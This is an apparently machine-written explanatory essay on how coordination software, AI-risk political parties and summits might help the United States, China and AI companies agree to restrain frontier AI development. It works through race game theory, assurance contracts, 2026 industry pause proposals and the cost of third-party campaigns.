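# Coordination technologies, political parties and summits as ways to reach global agreement on AI risk

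## Why AI risk calls for agreement between countries, and what counts as success

Coordination technologies, political parties focused on AI risk and international AI summits are three proposed ways to get countries and companies to work together to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A coordination technology is software, or a design for an institution, that makes it easier to find an agreement, conclude it, or check that the other side is keeping it. The political parties campaign mainly on AI and push for stricter limits by seeking votes or influence over larger parties. The summits are a series of meetings between governments that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The dangers include accidents, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains.

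An agreement on AI risk would need only a few parties. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most advanced systems, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese firms such as Alibaba. The governments of the United States and China could together restrain nearly all of these companies. Middle powers such as Britain, France, South Korea and India can host talks, test models and put pressure on those two governments, but they cannot stop the most advanced work on their own.

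In public, the United States and China are far apart on AI, but they do talk. President Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Xi, by contrast, had spent the year calling for international cooperation. In September, after months of incidents with AI agents and calls from company heads to slow down, the two governments had agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

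### Slowing down alone

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulation games about AI development, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. A government can end a race among its own companies by passing a law, but no higher authority can do this for the United States and China. A race between them ends through agreement, force, or one side's victory.

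Losing control of a powerful AI system would threaten both the country that built it and its rivals. A country that holds back its own companies therefore still faces the risk its rivals create, and it gives up part of its lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this objection to a 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, warning that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

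How much a pause by one country improves safety depends on the size of its lead and on what happens when that lead is gone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a scenario where the leading country is six months ahead. Its rival makes 81 percent of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, the rival has less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both race at full speed, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries do so.

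On those figures, a lone pause is at first almost as good as a joint one, contrary to what the usual argument suggests. But at 12 months the lone leader has no lead left and must restart or fall behind, while two countries that pause together can continue to 24 months, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7 percent. These results depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level ends the danger from both programmes, for example by some defensive intervention. If each programme instead continues until it is finished, the risk is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. The percentages therefore show how pausing alone uses up a country's lead, but they are not estimates of real risk.

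In the same model, some domestic rules are worse than having no rule. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent when Gan leaves the rival out. With the rival racing, the same cap raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late, when systems are most capable and most dangerous, and the rival catches up at that point.

### Two games

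Whether two rivals can agree to restrain themselves depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Game theorists show this with small tables of payoffs. Suppose two countries each choose to pause or to race. In the invented payoffs below, higher numbers are better, and the two games differ in only one number.

| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
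| Both pause | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One pauses, the other races | 0 for the one that pauses, 3 for the racer | 0 for the one that pauses, 5 for the racer |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can either bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. Let *p* be the probability that the other country pauses. Pausing yields 4 if the other country pauses and nothing if it races, for an average of 4*p*. Racing yields 3 if the other country pauses and 2 if it races, for an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore the better choice when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which happens when the other country is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A country that is 90 percent sure its rival will pause expects 3.6 from pausing and 2.9 from racing. If it is only 50 percent sure, it expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing,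 so racing is the better choice.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is now 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing for every probability from 0 to 1. Both countries still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does best by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause.

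The shift from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma is gradual. When a lone racer's payoff rises to 3.5, the required confidence rises to 80 percent, and at 4 it reaches 100 percent. Fear of the race itself has a more limited effect. Cutting the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 lowers the required confidence in the stag hunt from two-thirds to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same cut does not change the better choice, since racing is still ahead by one point at every probability. Persuading governments that a race is dangerous therefore makes agreement easier if they are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to raise the payoff for the side that keeps it or reduce what a cheat can gain, for example through inspections backed by a response.

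Writers on AI disagree about which game the great powers are playing. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, the dangers of superintelligence mean that each state would rather cooperate, and races only if it expects the other to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, because letting the rival get there first looks worse. It holds that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a serious objection if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a promise can work without changing the payoffs if it convinces each state that the other will hold back.

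Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how one game can turn into the other in *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI means AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing see. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then lower the value of a joint race to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Racing still never does worse than holding back. But if cooperation brings any further benefit, and they argue that it brings several, holding back becomes the better choice when the rival also holds back. They also point out that a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so the rival's likely choice isn't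 fixed. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

Gan, by contrast, builds the prisoner's dilemma in from the start. He gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control over the future a value of 4, which the two sides share equally unless one secretly advances without being caught. After accounting for costs and the risk of catastrophe, a side gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it races alone, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival races. He says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, although they strongly affect the result. If control were worth less than 2 and his other inputs stayed the same, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

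Roussel and colleagues find that the answer depends on conditions. In their model, near-equal rivals always race if they see a large prize for winning and expect only modest harm from losing control. As the harm they expect grows, their choice first comes to depend on trust, and eventually each would pause even without trusting the other. A smaller prize for the winner and real doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a joint pause easier to sustain. They believe that the perceived harm is rising. Their reading of this trend deserves some caution, because the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban. The model's point that governments act on the risk they perceive is more likely to hold up.

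The game may also differ by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is not a finding, but it is plausible because there is much less to gain from cheating on a shared testing standard than from secretly advancing capability.

### Two tables

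Both games treat a country as one player with a single set of preferences, which no government has. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, leaders bargain with their foreign counterparts over a tentative deal. At Level II, each leader negotiates with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at home, and each side's constituents accept or reject the deal. A country's win-set is Putnam's term for all the deals that would win approval at home, and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and Putnam writes that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that no deal could win approval in both countries.

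Approval may mean a formal vote, as when two-thirds of the US Senate must consent to a treaty. It may also mean that an agency or an industry cooperates. Level II exists outside democracies too. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special say over the ratification of a naval treaty. China also has a Level II, although no opposition party can take part in it.

The two levels create two ways of breaking a promise. A government may cheat because it gains by cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. Or it may fail to deliver because people at home will not let it, which he calls involuntary defection. For example, American negotiators agreed in trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, and a clever negotiator may pass off voluntary defection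 as involuntary.

In this framework, coordination technology works on Level I, by helping negotiators find a deal inside both win-sets and, later, by making cheating easier to detect. It does little for a president whose legislature rejects the deal. A party devoted to AI risk works on Level II. It tries to enlarge the set of restraints that its country would accept, and to make breaking them politically damaging for whoever governs. It can do this only where elections are competitive, so it could work in the United States but not in China. A larger win-set also weakens a country's bargaining position, because other countries can press for more from a government whose voters would accept almost any pause.

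Summits provide an occasion, a deadline and a shared text. They can also strengthen one side of a domestic debate, as in Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Chancellor Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national output, President Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Fukuda of Japan agreed to new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been losing the argument. Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured. If that pattern holds for AI, a summit can strengthen a domestic faction that wants restraint, but it will achieve little where no such faction exists.

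### Output, behaviour and outcome

Judging any of these tools requires deciding whether to count outputs, changes in behaviour or outcomes. An output is a text or a body, such as a declaration, a treaty or a testing institute. Behaviour changes when a government or company acts differently because of that output. An outcome is the fall in risk that follows.

Anyone can verify an output by reading it. The other two involve claims about cause, so assessing them requires an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which social scientists call the counterfactual. If a company signs a promise to test its models but had already planned to test them, keeping the promise changes nothing. An agreement can also seem to have failed because risk rose after it, even though risk would have risen further without it.

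The output at Bonn was the package deal. The participants' behaviour followed it almost completely, though Carter delayed full decontrol of oil prices until October 1981, after the presidential election. Putnam concludes that the policies would "very probably" not have come about on the same scale and timetable without the summit, though he grants that this claim is harder to establish than the rest. Part of his evidence is testimony from insiders. An official at the Japanese finance ministry, which had lost the fight, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure", while one at the trade ministry guessed half. Officials have reasons to blame or credit foreigners, so this evidence is modest, but it is more than most summits have. The outcome is harder to judge, and economists were still debating a decade later whether the policies had been wise. It is harder still for AI, because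 nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, and the results of models like Gan's can change by tens of percentage points when one assumption changes.

The legal form of an agreement is separate from its effect. A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong for which others can demand redress. Non-binding agreements include summit declarations, joint statements and the voluntary commitments of companies. A party that breaks one loses only reputation and goodwill. These agreements are quicker to conclude and can often avoid a vote in the legislature, although they still need the cooperation of the people who must carry them out. The Bonn summit pledge was non-binding. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided on his, so he could have taken the benefits without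 doing his part. He kept the promise because breaking it would have done political and diplomatic damage.

A recent understanding on AI shows how much an agreement's legal force and its practical effect can differ. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI stays under human control. A spoken understanding that the two sides report differently is about as weak as a summit's output can be. Even if both militaries fully honour Bessent's version, it will have changed their behaviour only if at least one of them would otherwise have let an AI system make such decisions alone.

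## The case for coordination technology

Supporters of coordination technology point out that some deals never happen even though they would benefit every party. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes many of these failures to the bargaining process, which is slow and expensive and often requires each side to reveal secrets. If a deal would bring two parties a joint gain of 10 but cost them 12 to negotiate, they will sensibly not pursue it. If software cuts the negotiating cost to 4, they will make the deal and share a net gain of 6.

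AI could cut these costs because it processes large amounts of information quickly, which makes talks among many parties easier to manage. If an AI system is secure enough, two rivals can each show it information they would never show each other, and receive only its conclusions. Researchers at Forethought think better coordination might be "close to necessary" for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely. Competition pushes developers to race, but if they could coordinate, they would at least be able to choose caution. The researchers offer a set of designs with their own guesses about feasibility, and say they are not yet confident which are best.

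### What the tools would do

Forethought considers fast facilitation the tool closest to ready. An AI system interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and drafts a proposal. Members approve it or object, and the system revises it until it has broad support. Forethought calls this fairly feasible today and points to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. Developers still have to show that fast facilitation works better than an ordinary meeting, and to stop participants from getting their way by lying or by giving the AI hidden instructions.

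A Japanese political party, Team Mirai, already works in a similar way, according to *Supercooperation* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a workshop in Seoul. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The proposal goes forward only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If it gains enough public backing, the party's legislators may submit it to parliament, where Team Mirai won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending a vaccination programme to men, and it takes no position of its own on divisive issues. The method therefore works at the scale of a national party, but mostly on questions where people's wishes don't conflict.

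In automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates bargain through a neutral AI mediator. Suppose one AI company would accept up to four weeks of outside testing before each release, and another insists on at least three. The mediator learns both limits in confidence and proposes a length between them. The delegates take the proposal back to their companies and explain how hard it would be to get better terms.

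A company might still gain by misstating its limit. Forethought concedes that theorems rule out a mediator that both finds most of the good deals and always makes honesty the best strategy, so designers can only try to reduce how often lying helps. Current systems are good enough for low-stakes experiments, such as agreeing on an office temperature, but they lack the security that a high-stakes negotiation needs. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a delegate pursues its user's real interests instead of pleasing the user in the short term. Governments would need both that security and that guarantee before they let software bargain over national security.

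Cheap arbitration would help people make deals they avoid because a dispute could be ruinous. The parties agree in their contract to send disputes to an AI adjudicator, and they confirm its reading of the terms before they start. If a dispute arises, the system gathers documents, interviews both sides and issues a reasoned decision. It may also release money the parties set aside. The losing party can pay a small fee for another automated review or a larger one for a review by human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

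Language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. But Forethought doubts their judgement in high-stakes cases, and they handle conflicting evidence about physical events badly. That is a serious weakness for an AI agreement, because a dispute might depend on what a rival's data centre was doing last month. The parties would also need proof that the adjudicator was neutral, and courts willing to enforce its decisions, but no such court exists for disputes between the United States and China.

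In Forethought's design for "background networking", AI helpers match potential partners by comparing what people want and can offer. A helper reveals just enough about two people for them to decide whether to talk. Forethought thinks current systems could do this, although the service would be of little use until many people had joined. It has no good answer to the privacy problem. Companies and governments could use widely visible data for surveillance, but complete privacy would let criminals use the service to find accomplices. Such a tool might connect safety researchers at rival AI companies who favour the same rule. It would do little for the American and Chinese governments, which already know they have to deal with each other.

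Structured transparency gives an AI system access to an institution's internal records inside a secure environment. The system compares the records with the institution's public claims and reports any mismatch without releasing the records themselves. Forethought suggests this might prevent cases like the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A regulator could use the same method to check whether an AI company runs the safety tests it advertises. Forethought believes that today's systems could do the basic comparison fairly reliably. It is less sure that false alarms would be rare enough across huge archives, or that the system could cope with an institution that falsifies its records. Continuous access to records would probably also require new legislation. Confidential AI auditors, which would let rivals check each other in the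 same way, are even harder to build.

Forethought calls tools that analyse institutional rules "charter tech". A user gives the system a constitution, a company charter or a draft treaty, and it models who would gain power, predicts how the rules might fail, searches for ways to abuse them and suggests safer wording. For instance, it might flag that a draft pause agreement lets a country withdraw as soon as it has seen its rival's plans. Forethought would begin with online communities that change their rules often, so that developers can compare predictions with what happens. It wants access to be wide because a person planning to exploit a weak charter could use the same analysis.

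### Pledges that take effect only if others sign

An assurance contract is an older coordination technology that works without AI. Each signer has to act only if enough others sign by a set date. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains it with the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The dike protects everyone, including people who did not help build it, and a half-built dike is useless. The table gives one resident's payoff.

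| The resident's choice | Others do not help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| No contract: stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| No contract: help | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign: refuse | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign: sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: sign | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, the resident does better by staying at home whatever the others do. If the mayor starts work only when enough people have signed, nobody wastes effort on a dike that fails, so the loss of 100 disappears. The resident still gains 50 by letting the others do the work, which economists call free-riding. If the mayor requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal stops the project.

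Even then the project may fail. If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects others to refuse will refuse too, and that expectation can spread through the town. Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays the signers if the quorum is not reached. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him. Suppose the contract requires every donor to sign and pays each signer $5 if it fails. A donor who signs gains $20 if everyone else signs and $5 if someone refuses, while a donor who refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do (hence "dominant"), so in theory everyone signs and the sponsor never has to pay the bonus.

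This result depends on the quorum including everyone and on the sponsor knowing what the project is worth to each person. If the sponsor asks for fewer signatures than there are people, exactly that number sign and the rest free-ride. In another version of the model, people's valuations of the project differ and are private. If those valuations are spread evenly, the group is large and the project costs nothing to produce, then a profit-maximising sponsor sets the quorum at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only half the time. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that, for the same reason, these contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions. There are only a handful of AI companies, so a sponsor could study each one closely, but each would have a reason to understate how much it wanted a pause.

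Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested the bonus in the laboratory (*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, 2021). They put students into groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student had a private value for the project of between 20 and 100, so on average it was worth twice its cost to the group. If a group missed the target, its members got their money back, and in some rounds they also received a bonus of 20 percent of what they had offered.

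| Bonus if the target is missed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86.2 |
| 20% on all contributions | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29.0 |
| 20% on contributions in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 49.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between them was not significant. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered, because students who saw little early cooperation were less likely to contribute later. Even with the better bonus, a third of these worthwhile projects failed. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk on the method, reports that sponsors end up paying the bonus about a third of the time, although theory predicts they never will. An earlier experiment, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, also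 found that people respond to the bonus as predicted but depart from the theory in systematic ways.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, found that a sponsor can signal confidence in a project by offering a bonus. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), in Marginal Revolution, describes the evidence as coming from lab experiments. These are good evidence that a bonus persuades more people to sign, but the experiments did not test whether signers would keep their word, because the software held the students' money and they could not take it back. An AI company that promised to pause would still have its chips and staff, so it could resume work.

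### Five AI companies and a quorum

Suppose five companies each choose to pause or race, with payoffs like those in either the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each company gets 4 if all five pause and 2 if all five race. If four pause and one races, the four get 3 each, since one racing company is less dangerous than five. The racer gets 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one company gets when the other four have signed a pledge to pause.

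| The fifth company's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of four: sign and pause | 4 | 4 |
| Quorum of four: stay out and race | 3 | 5 |
| Quorum of five: sign and pause | 4 | 4 |
| Quorum of five: refuse, so that all five race | 2 | 2 |
| Either quorum: sign, then race in secret | 3 | 5 |

With a quorum of four, the fifth company joins willingly in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it stays out and gets a payoff of 5 while the others pause. The other four each get 3, which is still better than the 2 they would get if the pledge collapsed, so the pledge can hold. But every company would prefer to be the one that stays out, and if two hold out, only three sign and all five race.

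With a quorum of five, no company can stay out while the others are bound by the agreement. A company that refuses gets 2 instead of 4, so each has a reason to sign in both games. But the quorum also gives each company a veto. If one refuses because it believes it would win the race or distrusts the text, the other four have no agreement. If each company is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others, all five sign only 59 percent of the time, while at least four sign 92 percent of the time.

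A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, another LessWrong post, objects that in real life nobody can get every beneficiary to sign, and that a smaller quorum brings back the free-rider problem. This objection is strong for a town of thousands but weaker for five companies, which can meet in one room. Even then, a sixth company could appear after the five have signed.

The last row of the table shows that a pledge by itself solves the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, as with two countries, the assurance that the others have joined is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signer still gains 1 by cheating, so the pledge works only if something outside it penalizes cheating. Tabarrok's bonus doesn't help, because the sponsor pays it when the quorum fails, and the temptation to cheat comes after the quorum succeeds.

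A deposit that each company loses if it is caught racing could help. If keeping the promise is worth 4 and secret racing is worth 5 before any penalty, a deposit of 2 makes keeping the promise better when the chance of getting caught is above 50%. With a deposit of 10, the chance only has to be above 10%. But companies would have to trust whoever held the money, and somebody would have to detect the cheating.

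Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so it doesn't show which one the companies are in. The difference is whether a company would stop if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped. Public statements are poor evidence of this, since a company that planned to cheat would also call for a joint pause.

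### Attempts at a joint pause

Several people and companies have proposed conditional pauses. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post, describes the one closest to Tabarrok's design. Each employee who signed would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees from every leading laboratory in the world signed the same text. The plan leaves both numbers open and begins with a survey to find out which version, if any, researchers would sign. Requiring signatures from every laboratory prevents a company from gaining by staying out, but it gives each laboratory's staff a veto. The post raises the possibility that Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to take part, and asks whether Western researchers would still sign without them. It also claims that the survey would be useful even if the pause never happened,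 because it would show what holds researchers back. That claim is reasonable, but a survey alone would be far from achieving a pause.

In June 2026 Anthropic described a pause that companies would carry out together. According to Fudan University, leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, provided each could verify the others' compliance. Anthropic argued that a company stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It then announced plans to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how such a pause could work. The pause would work like an assurance contract, but the planned discussions don't commit anyone to it.

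Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by 30 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. The petition asks for an international ability to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text does not call for a pause. Signers make no promise about their own work, even a conditional one, so signing shows concern but requires little of them.

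On 12 September, the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company and setting agreed limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Neither company made a similar commitment to slow down. This fits the five-company example, because a company that admits evaluators before its rivals do loses little ground, while one that slows down first loses ground immediately.

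OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and were working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Such a body could one day run a pledge with a quorum and a deadline. The proposals so far would not work as assurance contracts, because the employees' plan has no fixed quorum and the executives' promises on evaluators have no penalty for a company that breaks them.

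### Cartels, competition law and slow diplomats

Software that helps people cooperate also helps those who collude against everyone else. Forethought itself warns that confidential tools in particular could serve price-fixers, criminal gangs and people plotting a coup, and that AI companies could use them to collude against the public. Five companies could use the same private channel to agree on a pause and to fix prices.

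The paper replies that the benefits are very large, that other people will build these tools anyway with less care, and that better coordination would help the rest of society defend itself. It calls for "defense-favoured" versions, which means choosing projects carefully instead of speeding up every kind of coordination tool. It also argues that small groups with clear interests already find it easier to organise than large ones. This supports tools for large groups, such as open facilitation. It gives less support to tools for secret negotiation, because a pause agreement among rivals would involve a small group with a great deal to hide. The open tools carry the least risk of misuse, but they are also the least useful to governments that will not show each other their secrets. The paper treats the balance of harm and benefit as an open question and reports finding no convincing analysis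 of it.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle for companies. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit production, and a joint decision to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. According to Business Today, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver that would let the companies coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. But Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, and Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one.

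The two positions may concern different things. Companies can share test methods and still compete freely, but a common limit on how fast they may advance would restrict competition. OpenAI's confidence is therefore more persuasive for testing than for a slowdown, and no company's opinion binds a court. A government could avoid the difficulty by imposing the limit itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. Amodei's plan asks for the American government's help, but President Trump has dismissed the companies' concerns and attacked their efforts to slow development. In the United States, both a waiver and a law would therefore need help from a government that opposes a slowdown.

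Diplomats will probably adopt these tools later than businesses do. Forethought expects this because companies, unlike foreign ministries, make money by negotiating faster. It wants philanthropists and governments to pay for early versions, and developers to build a public record of performance so that officials have reason to trust the tools when they are ready. This advice is sensible if there is time to follow it, but the tools will not help in a crisis that comes before foreign ministries trust them.

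People who build such tools have doubts that go beyond timing. At the end of the Seoul workshop in July 2026, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and cooperation. They agreed most widely with a prediction that real political incentives will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. The poll records only one group's opinions, but most of the group develop or study the tools and had more reason than most people to be hopeful. Companies may well be the better place to start, since they buy new software quickly and only a few of them would need to sign. But although the software can find an agreement and count the signatures, a company that gains more by racing will still race.

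## The case for a political party devoted to AI risk

Even if a company gains more by racing, a government can stop it by law. Supporters of an AI party want voters to push governments into passing such laws. *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025) proposes a party for the US, one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. Andrea Venzon, an Italian political organiser, wants a movement that works in many countries at once, and he has helped to found two such movements.

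### A party for the United States

Kuperman thinks only government can restrain the race between AI companies. Government also has far more money, and he suggests the United States could spend $100 billion a year on safety research, less than 15 percent of its defence budget. When he wrote, the government was doing little. He puts direct federal support for such research at about $20 million over 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration called for removing regulation in its AI Action Plan.

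He doubts that lobbying can change this. He cites Amy McKay's finding that it takes 3.5 lobbyists for a new proposal to offset one against it, and he expects the AI industry to have more lobbyists anyway. But McKay's finding is also a problem for a party, because any bill it inspired would face the same lobbyists. Advocates of regulation are also richer than he expected. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that they outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates).

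Kuperman thinks a party can succeed without winning elections by getting AI risk into national debates, making strict positions respectable, and threatening to take votes from larger parties that ignore the subject. He points to Green parties and Ross Perot's campaigns as precedents, but his most concrete example is Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who averaged about 5 percent in the polls during his 2024 presidential campaign. Kennedy dropped out, endorsed Trump and received control of the federal health department, which then cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars in funding for mRNA vaccines. Many of his supporters probably backed him for reasons other than vaccine policy. An AI party could also attract people for a range of reasons and trade their support for one policy.

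Kuperman grants that future nominees may be less willing to make such a deal. A new party would also lack Kennedy's name, which was one of the best known in American politics.

The party would need positions on issues other than AI. Kuperman wants a moderate platform that neither left nor right can claim, with support for people who lose their jobs to AI. He first proposed keeping AI as the party's main focus, but later conceded that such a party would probably get nowhere and suggested a centrist party that spends 10 to 25 percent of its time on AI. The broader platform makes the party easier to vote for, but a larger party that lost 3 percent of the vote to the AI party would not know whether AI or some other part of the platform was the reason.

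On foreign policy, he wants the United States and China to commit jointly to rules for AI development. He thinks China would accept because the United States leads in both hardware and software, so China has "much to gain and little to lose" from a binding agreement. This conclusion is hasty, because a country that is behind may also see a pause as a way to keep it in second place.

### What five percent of the vote would cost

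To estimate what the plan would cost, Kuperman divided each campaign's spending by its percentage of the vote for 31 presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2024. The 19 third-party campaigns spent an average of $6.0 million per percentage point, or $10.4 million after adjusting for inflation. For all 31, including the Democrats and Republicans, the average was $10.5 million, or $18.0 million adjusted. He acknowledges that the adjusted figures are too high because he treated every campaign as if it had taken place in 2004.

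He takes $18.0 million per percentage point as close to the worst case, so 5 percent of the vote in 2028 would cost about $90 million. It would cost about $20 million at the rate Jill Stein of the Green Party achieved in 2024. He calculates that $12 million could win 10 percent of the vote at the rate of Chase Oliver, the Libertarian candidate that year.

The table shows some of the campaigns in his data, without adjustment for inflation.

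| Candidate | Spending | Share of the vote | Spending per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Barr, 2008 | $1.4 million | 0.40% | $3.5 million |
| Gary Johnson, 2012 | $3.1 million | 0.99% | $3.1 million |
| Randall Terry, 2012 | $0.3 million | 0.01% | $26.6 million |
| Gary Johnson, 2016 | $13.3 million | 3.28% | $4.0 million |
| Chase Oliver, 2024 | $0.5 million | 0.42% | $1.1 million |
| Jill Stein, 2024 | $2.2 million | 0.56% | $4.0 million |
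| Cornel West, 2024 | $1.3 million | 0.05% | $24.0 million |

Kuperman's average of $6.0 million per percentage point of the vote overstates what third-party campaigns have typically spent, because two tiny campaigns distort it. Terry and West won about 0.06 percent of the vote between them but account for 45 percent of the sum used to calculate the average. The median campaign spent $3.4 million per point. All 19 together spent $42 million and won 10.7 points over six elections, or $3.9 million per point.

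But none of these figures shows what one more percentage point of the vote would cost. Suppose a party on the ballot gets 0.4 percent of the vote without spending anything, and each further point costs $5 million. A campaign that spends $500,000 gets 0.5 percent, at an average of $1 million per point. Multiplying that average by five suggests that 5 percent of the vote would cost $5 million, when it would cost $23 million.

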